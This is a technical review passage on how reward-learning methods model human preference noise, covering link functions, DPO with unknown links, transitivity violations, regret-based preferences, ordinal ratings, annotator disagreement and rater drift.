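Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask the same question about human behaviour in general. They show that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

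In the tail of a link function, a small bias in the expert's choices can have a large effect on the inferred margin. Under a logistic model with a slope of 1, a win rate of 99% implies a margin of 4.6, and 99.9% implies 6.9, so a bias of 0.9 percentage points increases the margin by half. Near a win rate of 50%, the same bias would change the margin by less than 0.04. If a bias raises the win rate to 100%, the inferred margin is infinite.

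The experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021) are less reassuring about common practice. They tested how well a program could infer rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with various kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving environment. The program was either given the kind of irrationality or assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose according to the many-option version of the logistic model. Performance varied much more between these two conditions than between kinds of irrationality, so the wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

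In one example, a short-sighted person is in a grid world with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she sees only the bottom reward and walks towards it. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much better, although she never considered that reward.

This mistake is more serious than using a Gaussian curve instead of a logistic one. The short-sighted person responds to a different quantity from the one the program calculates, so the first of Li and Duan's conditions fails and no link function can correct the inference. The same problem would arise in a comparison if the expert judged a robot's movement by its last two seconds while the program added up the reward over the whole movement.

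### Head-to-head tests in robotics

The ideal experiment would vary only the noise model and use answers from real people. The published comparisons of whole systems are far from this ideal.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) compared two ways of learning a reward in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The first was a linear program with no noise model. It maximised the total margin in favour of the chosen options, counted negative margins double and kept every weight between −1 and 1. The second was a Bayesian method that used the mixture of a step function and a sigmoid as its noise model. They took either the most likely sample or the mean from its posterior.

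The linear program did best in the 25-state grid world that Akrour and colleagues had used, where it also beat their system. In a bicycle-balancing task, the linear program and the posterior mean did about equally well. In a pendulum swing-up task, the linear program plateaued first, but the most likely sample did better later. Solving the linear program took less than 0.1 seconds, while sampling from the posterior took between 80 and 150 seconds.

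The answers in these experiments came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, so allowing for mistakes could not help. The results therefore don't show that noise models are unnecessary. Wirth and colleagues left noisy preferences for future work.

The mixture of a step function and a sigmoid would probably also handle an expert's errors poorly. After n answers, the step function has a weight of (n − 1)/n and the sigmoid 1/n. With 25 answers, a reward function that contradicts one of them loses 3.2 nats more log-likelihood than it would under the sigmoid alone, and this extra penalty keeps growing as answers come in. The sigmoid mainly breaks ties between reward functions that satisfy equally many answers. A further problem with the comparison with Akrour's system is that the two systems also differ in how they choose questions and improve the policy.

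The other comparison pits the averaged clipped linear model against the Gaussian one. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues set their results beside those of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, whose robot learned with probit noise. The numbers favour the clipped model, but the noise is only one of many differences:

| | Akrour and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise model | Averaged clipped linear | Gaussian |
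| What the program learns | A reward for trajectories | The parameters of a policy |
| Demonstrations | Long | Short |
| Prior knowledge | Little | Which starting states are interesting |
| Bicycle controls | Continuous | Five discrete actions |
| Answers needed, cart-pole | About 2 | About 15 |
| Answers needed, bicycle | About 15 | About 20 |

Akrour and colleagues attribute the improvement on the bicycle to the second row. Learning a reward for trajectories instead of for policy parameters left a fifth as many numbers to estimate.

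The cart-pole results are a stronger argument against crediting the noise model. Quadrupling M for the simulated expert or for the program left the average at two answers, so the shape of the curve is unlikely to explain a gap between two answers and 15. A better explanation is that the program described each trajectory by only nine features, one of them centred near the balanced position. The program soon gave that feature the highest weight and had little else to learn.

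Each system also learned from a different simulated expert, who made the kind of errors that system's noise model assumes, so neither result shows how the noise models would handle the same errors.

### Treating the link as unknown

A program can estimate the link together with the reward instead of choosing between links. Econometricians have studied this for decades, usually with rewards that depend on a fixed number of parameters. Kallus extends the idea to language models trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO.

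The starting point is the same as DPO's. Developers want a policy with a high average reward that stays within a set distance of a reference model. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best policy π* satisfies

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y a response, π_ref the reference model and β a number that depends on the permitted distance. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another gives

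r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = β·t

where

t = log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π*(y₀ | x)/π_ref(y₀ | x))

DPO puts β·t into the logistic curve to get the probability of choosing y₁. Kallus instead allows any increasing curve, so the probability is Ψ(t) for some unknown Ψ. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through the single number t. The unknown β becomes part of Ψ, since it only stretches or shrinks the curve horizontally.

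The answers can determine the policy even if Ψ can be any increasing curve. A program could replace t with t³ in every comparison and adjust Ψ to compensate, but the new values would not add up across comparisons. For three responses to one prompt, the index t from the first to the third must equal the sum of the steps from the first to the second and from the second to the third. If the steps are 1 and 2, the total is 3. After cubing, the steps are 1 and 8, which sum to 9, but the total is 27. Only multiplication by a constant preserves such sums, so a sufficiently varied set of responses determines t up to its scale. The permitted distance from the reference model then fixes the scale.

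Kallus proposes three ways to fit the model.

**Profiling** finds the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy and scores the policy by the likelihood under that curve. The curve is easy to compute. The program sorts the comparisons by t and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. For example, if the outcomes in order of t are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means y₁ won, the fitted probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Finding the best policy is harder, because the score can change abruptly as the policy changes. Kallus proves that the method eventually finds the right policy but does not show how quickly.

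**Orthogonalizing** estimates the curve by smoothing. For each comparison, it uses how often y₁ won in other comparisons with similar values of t. The method is named for a property of the resulting objective that makes it insensitive to small errors in the curve. The effect of these errors on the policy is roughly quadratic, so an error ten times smaller has about a hundredth of the effect. Because the curve doesn't have to increase, the objective is the same for t and −t, and the program has to check afterwards that the policy doesn't prefer the worse responses.

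**Ranking** avoids estimating a curve. It takes one comparison that y₁ won and another that y₁ lost, and checks whether t is higher in the first. Plain accuracy only checks whether t is on the correct side of zero. Because ranking measures comparisons against each other, it also learns which margins are wide and which are narrow. However, its guarantee is weaker. In one example with a fairly complex class of policies, the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for orthogonalizing and n^(−1/12) for ranking, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data with orthogonalizing and about 4,000 times as much with ranking.

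Gradient descent can't optimise a count of correctly ordered pairs, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss. If sᵢ is the index in favour of the response that won comparison i, ordinary DPO sums log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) over the comparisons, while the ranking version sums log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))) over pairs of comparisons. This is a small change to existing code, but it brings a logistic curve back into a method designed to avoid one, and the guarantee for exact ranking no longer applies directly.

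### How the unknown-link methods performed

Kallus tested all three methods against DPO on simulated choices among ten actions. The policy was a small neural network with 20 inputs. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated each setting 1,000 times. The simulated expert's link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted to the right by a and the other to the left:

F(u) = ½·σ(4(u − a)) + ½·σ(4(u + a))

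Here σ is the logistic function, not a noise scale. With a = 0, this is an ordinary logistic curve. With a = 1.5, the largest shift, the curve has a flat stretch in the middle, so the expert is close to guessing until the difference becomes noticeable and then quickly becomes reliable. She picks the better option 51% of the time at u = 0.5, 56% at u = 1, 75% at u = 1.5 and 94% at u = 2.

All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift increased, DPO's policies earned less and less reward. The ranking method still did well under small shifts but also declined at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. Orthogonalizing did best at every setting. Profiling earned less reward but was hardly affected by the shift.

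The largest shift is an extreme test. A logistic curve of any slope differs from this link by at least 0.12 at some point, more than ten times the largest gap between matched Gaussian and logistic curves. The experiment shows that a badly wrong link can harm DPO, but it provides little evidence on whether replacing the logistic curve with a Gaussian one would matter.

A second experiment used a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The language model wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Kallus generated a preference from the difference between their scores, using the same family of links. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic, and the new methods were more robust. But profiling and orthogonalizing were noisy at this scale, even though Kallus had mixed 5% of a logistic curve into both to stabilise training.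 The ranking version was the steadiest of the three. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions.

Neither experiment used human answers, so it is unclear whether real annotators' link functions differ enough from the logistic to justify the extra work. The methods also need far more data than a robot's teacher can provide. With 20 answers, the sorted outcomes would give only a rough step function for the link, and a flexible curve could easily account for mistakes that really came from a wrong reward.

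All three methods assume that the same curve applies to every comparison. If annotators are careful with medical questions and careless with jokes, two pairs with the same margin can have different win rates. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption, under which the curve may vary freely as long as the better option always wins more than half the time. A program can then learn by maximising accuracy, but in general it learns only which option is better, not by how much. Linear rewards are an exception, because their direction can be recovered. Even then, the error of the basic method with n answers shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so a tenfold improvement takes 1,000 times as many answers rather than 100.

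Other researchers relax different assumptions. Kallus cites 2024 work by Sun and colleagues on alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model for training reward models. A method by Xu and colleagues (2025) requires the preference model or the model of the reference policy to be correct, but doesn't require both. Zhang and Ying (2025) also allow an unknown link, and their method covers tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. As Kallus describes it, the method compares batches of trajectories and uses only the sign of the result to improve the policy. The sign shows which direction of change is better, so the method never has to convert a win rate into a margin, which is the step that requires a link.

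## Where human choices depart from all of these models

A model with an unknown link allows the link to take any increasing shape, but it still assumes that each choice depends on a single margin and that answers are independent of one another. People depart from both assumptions, and changing the link's shape cannot fix that.

### Choices that no single score can produce

Suppose an expert picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. If she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, she must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

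All margin-based models have this property. The margins of A over B and B over C are both at least zero, and the margin of A over C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Because F never decreases, the probability of choosing A over C is also at least as high as either of the other two probabilities. The proof doesn't otherwise depend on the shape of F, so it covers every link in use, with or without random answers.

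A single cycle in the answers doesn't refute these models. An expert who tosses a coin for each pair among three equally good options will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Testing whether an expert's choice probabilities are transitive requires asking about each pair repeatedly.

In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's choices between gambles can form a cycle. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He selected eight of 18 students after a preliminary session, and each of them compared every pair 20 times. Several usually took the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, because a difference of 1/24 was hard to see on the wheels that displayed the odds. But they usually took the better odds when comparing the two extreme gambles, because that difference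 was clear. These choices form a cycle, which no reward function can produce, whatever the noise.

Later analyses weakened this evidence. Iverson and Falmagne re-examined the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that people have transitive preferences that change from moment to moment, and their own experiment largely supported this. Even if they are right, the margin-based models can still fail, because someone who switches between rankings can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

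A more ordinary violation involves no cycle. In an old example from choice theory, a traveller can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome. She would almost always take Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, so strong stochastic transitivity implies that she should almost always take Paris plus a dollar over Rome. But the dollar would hardly affect her choice between the two cities.

Thurstone's original law can fit her choices because it allows the errors on two options to be correlated. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the scale on the margin is √(2 − 2ρ). Suppose the dollar is worth 0.2. The two Paris trips share almost all their errors, so with ρ = 0.99 the scale is 0.14 and she picks the extra dollar 92% of the time. Against Rome, with ρ = 0, the scale is 1.41 and she picks Paris plus a dollar only 56% of the time. Giving each option its own σ, as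 Fang and colleagues do, can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. Neither change can produce Tversky's cycle, because the option with the higher reward is still chosen more than half the time.

Choices can also depend on options outside the pair. Marketing researchers have found since the early 1980s that when people choose between products A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can make more people choose A. A robot's teacher sees a long series of behaviours, so a poor one she watched a minute ago might similarly affect her next answer. Showing pairs in random order stops such effects from always favouring the same option, but doesn't remove them from individual answers.

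### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A program can also use the wrong margin. Most programs that learn from comparisons of short clips of behaviour are built on the assumption that people judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available.

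Let V\*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy would expect to collect from state s onwards. If actions have no random effects, then

regret = V\*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

and the probability of preferring the first clip is the logistic function of regret₂ − regret₁. The link function stays the same, and only the margin changes.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

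Another example from Knox and colleagues compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return is higher for the car about to hit the wall, because the scrape loses points and the crash has not happened yet.

When actions have random effects, a good decision can turn out badly. The full model therefore sums V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

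To test the idea, Knox and colleagues trained people in a detailed grid world and asked them to compare clips from it. The regret model predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that matched human interests better. Moves in this grid world had no random effects, so the study doesn't show whether people overlook good and bad luck. One of the model's main assumptions is that people recognise the best decisions when they see them. The training helped participants do this, but a novice watching a surgical robot may not be able to.

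Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited regret-based choices identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, while choices based on partial return sometimes don't. Partial return can fail when attempts differ in length. If all the clips are equally long, adding two points to every step leaves every margin unchanged, but it can turn a loss of one point per step into a gain of one. A robot that would have hurried to its goal will then put off arriving. Partial return can also fail when people never make mistakes, because their answers then give only the order of the clips, and a robot that has to weigh risks also needs the size of the differences between them.

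*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program then learns the advantage Q\* − V\* of each step and treats it as the reward. This does no harm if the estimates are exact, because the best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so a robot that maximises the total still acts optimally. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant error added to every step, and even a small positive error would reward the robot for taking extra steps.

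Using regret properly takes more computation, because V\* depends on the reward function that the program is still learning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a shortcut called contrastive preference learning, which learns a policy directly from the comparisons. The paper itself instead looks at getting people to choose in the way the program assumes.

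The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no random effects. Complete chatbot answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the difference matters mainly for robots and other systems that learn from fragments of behaviour.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Most interfaces record only which option won, even when the expert thinks the two are equal or that one is far better. None of the noise models described so far assigns any probability to a tie. The simplest way to handle one is to count it as half a win for each option, which adds −½·log F(z) − ½·log F(−z) to the loss and pulls the margin towards zero.

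An ordered-threshold model does. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals, one for each permitted answer, and assumes that the expert reports the interval that contains her noisy impression of the margin. With F as the logistic curve,

P(answer k) = F(upper threshold of k − z) − F(lower threshold of k − z)

The lowest interval extends to minus infinity and the highest to plus infinity. The table shows the probabilities for seven permitted answers, with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

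| Answer about the first option | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Worse | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Slightly worse | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| About equal | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Better | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| Much better | 4.7% | 26.9% |

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language-model rewards and learns the thresholds together with the reward. Earlier projects adjusted the logistic loss by hand. Llama 2's developers required a wider margin for stronger preferences, and HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by up to three. Others replaced the labels with chosen probabilities, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. Choosing those two probabilities assumes reward differences of 2.9 and 0.6, without evidence that annotators use the terms for preference strength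 that way.

As with an unknown scale, the rewards and thresholds could grow without limit if the model fit the data perfectly. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds.

In one study, researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven-level human labels and scored them on two benchmarks, for 12 cases in all. A version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven cases. Hand-adjusted losses did best in four, but no single one did best in more than two. The symmetric version also beat one with independent thresholds in ten cases, which suggests that annotators use the two halves of the scale in much the same way.

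The improvement in predicting strength of preference was clearer. On 448 test comparisons, the symmetric model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted thresholds to reward models that were already trained, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Their validation figures for the symmetric model are higher, at about 55% and 85%, so its accuracy seems to vary considerably between datasets.

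They also report that the number of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 433 under the ordinary logistic loss to 282, and that the average margin on those pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in margin is harder to interpret, because the penalty on thresholds may have made all the rewards smaller, including those on correctly ranked pairs.

Afsharrad and colleagues found that shifting labels by one level hardly affected the symmetric model, even when they shifted the whole training set. They attribute this to the thresholds, which can adapt to a pool of annotators who habitually overstate their preferences. If half the pool overstates and half understates, the model has to fit both groups with the same thresholds.

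### Experts who disagree

Suppose half of a chatbot's annotators like blunt answers and half like tactful ones. Each person prefers one style by a margin of 4 on the logistic scale, and so chooses it 98% of the time. Together they choose the blunt answer in half the comparisons. A single reward function fits this rate perfectly with a margin of zero, as if one expert saw no difference between the answers and guessed.

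If the experts split 60 to 40 in favor of the blunt answer, it wins 59.6% of comparisons, which implies a margin of 0.39, about a tenth of the margin within either group. More data from the same people would only narrow the uncertainty around this figure.

Asking each annotator the same question twice would distinguish these annotators from indifferent experts. An indifferent expert repeats her answer half the time, while these annotators repeat theirs 96% of the time. The program can only use this difference if the dataset records who gave each answer, and many datasets don't.

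Pooling also discards much of the information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by a margin of 1 and 30% prefer B by a margin of 10. A wins 51% of the comparisons, although the average margin is 2.3 in favour of B. Whether B is the better choice is debatable, because each margin is measured relative to that person's own noise, and the minority's larger margin may just mean that they are more careful.

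With three options, people who are each consistent can produce a cycle as a group. If a third of them rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The same cycle appears in the choices of one person who switches between the three rankings equally often.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure the inconsistency with the cycle sum

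F⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + F⁻¹(P(B beats C)) + F⁻¹(P(C beats A))

where F is the logistic curve and F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a margin. The sum is zero for any choices that a reward function can reproduce. Here it is 3·log 2, or about 2.1, so every reward function fits at least one of the pairs badly.

They then split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, both of which depend on the model's features. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features can't tell apart. The agreement cost comes from differences that the features capture but that no single reward function can reconcile. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to increase the agreement cost because they expose more cycles.

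In the three-option example, if the features distinguish all three responses, the smallest possible avoidable loss is 0.057 nats per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the features are identical for A and C, the minimum is still 0.057 nats, but all of it is embedding loss. The fit is no better with the poorer features, and the conflict no longer shows up in the agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated choices, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A program with richer features can always ignore the additional distinctions, so its best possible loss cannot be higher. If the total rises again, it must be because of limited data or imperfect training, so the rise is not a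 good reason to prefer poor features.

A better fix is to learn a reward function for each person or group, as Simpson and Gurevych did for judgements of arguments, though this requires enough answers from each. Another is to directly model the probability that one response beats another, without using rewards. Dong and colleagues cite several such methods, including one by Munos and colleagues that looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that policy picks A, B and C equally often. This treats the three groups evenly, but any answer it picks is still not the first choice of two-thirds of the people.

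### Raters whose standards shift

Even one person's answers may change during a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no data on this, and their evidence about stress comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. They acknowledge that little is known about conditions in preference ranking.

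They calculate how much the effect would matter if it exists. Suppose 20% of answers come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises their chance of picking the supportive response by 15 percentage points. That response's overall win rate then rises by three points, and a rise from 50% to 53% increases the fitted margin by 0.12. Collecting more answers under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

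Training against the learned reward can then magnify it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, training multiplies the odds of producing the supportive response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. When λ = 0.1, that factor is about 3.3.

Shared conditions also undermine the assumption that answers are independent. If annotators work in groups of n and the correlation between answers within each group is ρ, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)·ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators who each give one answer provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The value 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for preference data.

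Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that the longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they will favour unconditional support. Testing this requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four are about how finished chatbots behave, such as giving unusually strong emotional support in response to prompts about grief or loneliness.

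Their planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the openly available model Tulu 3 8B and collect five responses to each. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompt. They acknowledge that it could not show that annotators' stress caused any difference.

Companies could check for drift more cheaply by repeating some comparisons at the start and end of a shift. If the answers to the same pairs moved in one direction, the noise model could include time on task. Testing a reward model on more answers from the same annotators would not expose the problem, because those answers would have the same bias.

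### Simulated teachers and a real crowd

Most tests of reward learning contain none of these departures, because the answers come from the noise model that the program assumes. An early attempt to change this was B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021. Its simulated teachers judge clips of robot behaviour and deviate from a perfect teacher in five ways:

- One chooses according to the logistic model.
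- One gives the wrong answer at a constant rate.
- One skips the question if neither clip is good enough.
- One declares a tie if the clips are too close.
- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The short-sighted teacher multiplies each reward by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1 and k is the number of steps before the end. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as one in the final step. A program that weights all rewards equally therefore computes the wrong margin. The skipping teacher is like the bored users Akrour and colleagues expected at the start of training, except that she declines to answer instead of guessing.

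The learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested in B-Pref did worse with some of these simulated teachers than with a perfect one. But each teacher represents one person with one fixed reward function, so B-Pref doesn't include disagreement between experts, preferences that change over time, or judgements based on regret.

Real crowdworkers can depart from the models in all of these ways at once. Zhou and Biyik's five methods all predicted the crowdsourced labels poorly, and none of them did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones. Active questions had clearly helped three of the five methods when the labels were simulated and roughly 5% to 15% of them were mistakes.

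Zhou and Biyik blame the poor predictions on differences between annotators, which a belief centred on a single reward function can't represent. Those differences would also help explain why active questioning failed. The program chooses comparisons that should settle which of its candidate rewards is right, but if two groups of annotators disagree about a comparison, the answer depends mostly on who is asked.

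They didn't test this explanation, and other departures could have the same effect. Their reward model adds up the rewards within a clip, so it would also predict poorly if people judged the clips by regret. Careless answers would lower every method's score too. Repeating some questions, both to the same annotators and to different ones, would help to distinguish these causes. Careless annotators would often contradict themselves, while annotators with different tastes would mostly contradict each other. If the answers were consistent in both respects but didn't match the model's predictions, the margin would be the most likely cause.
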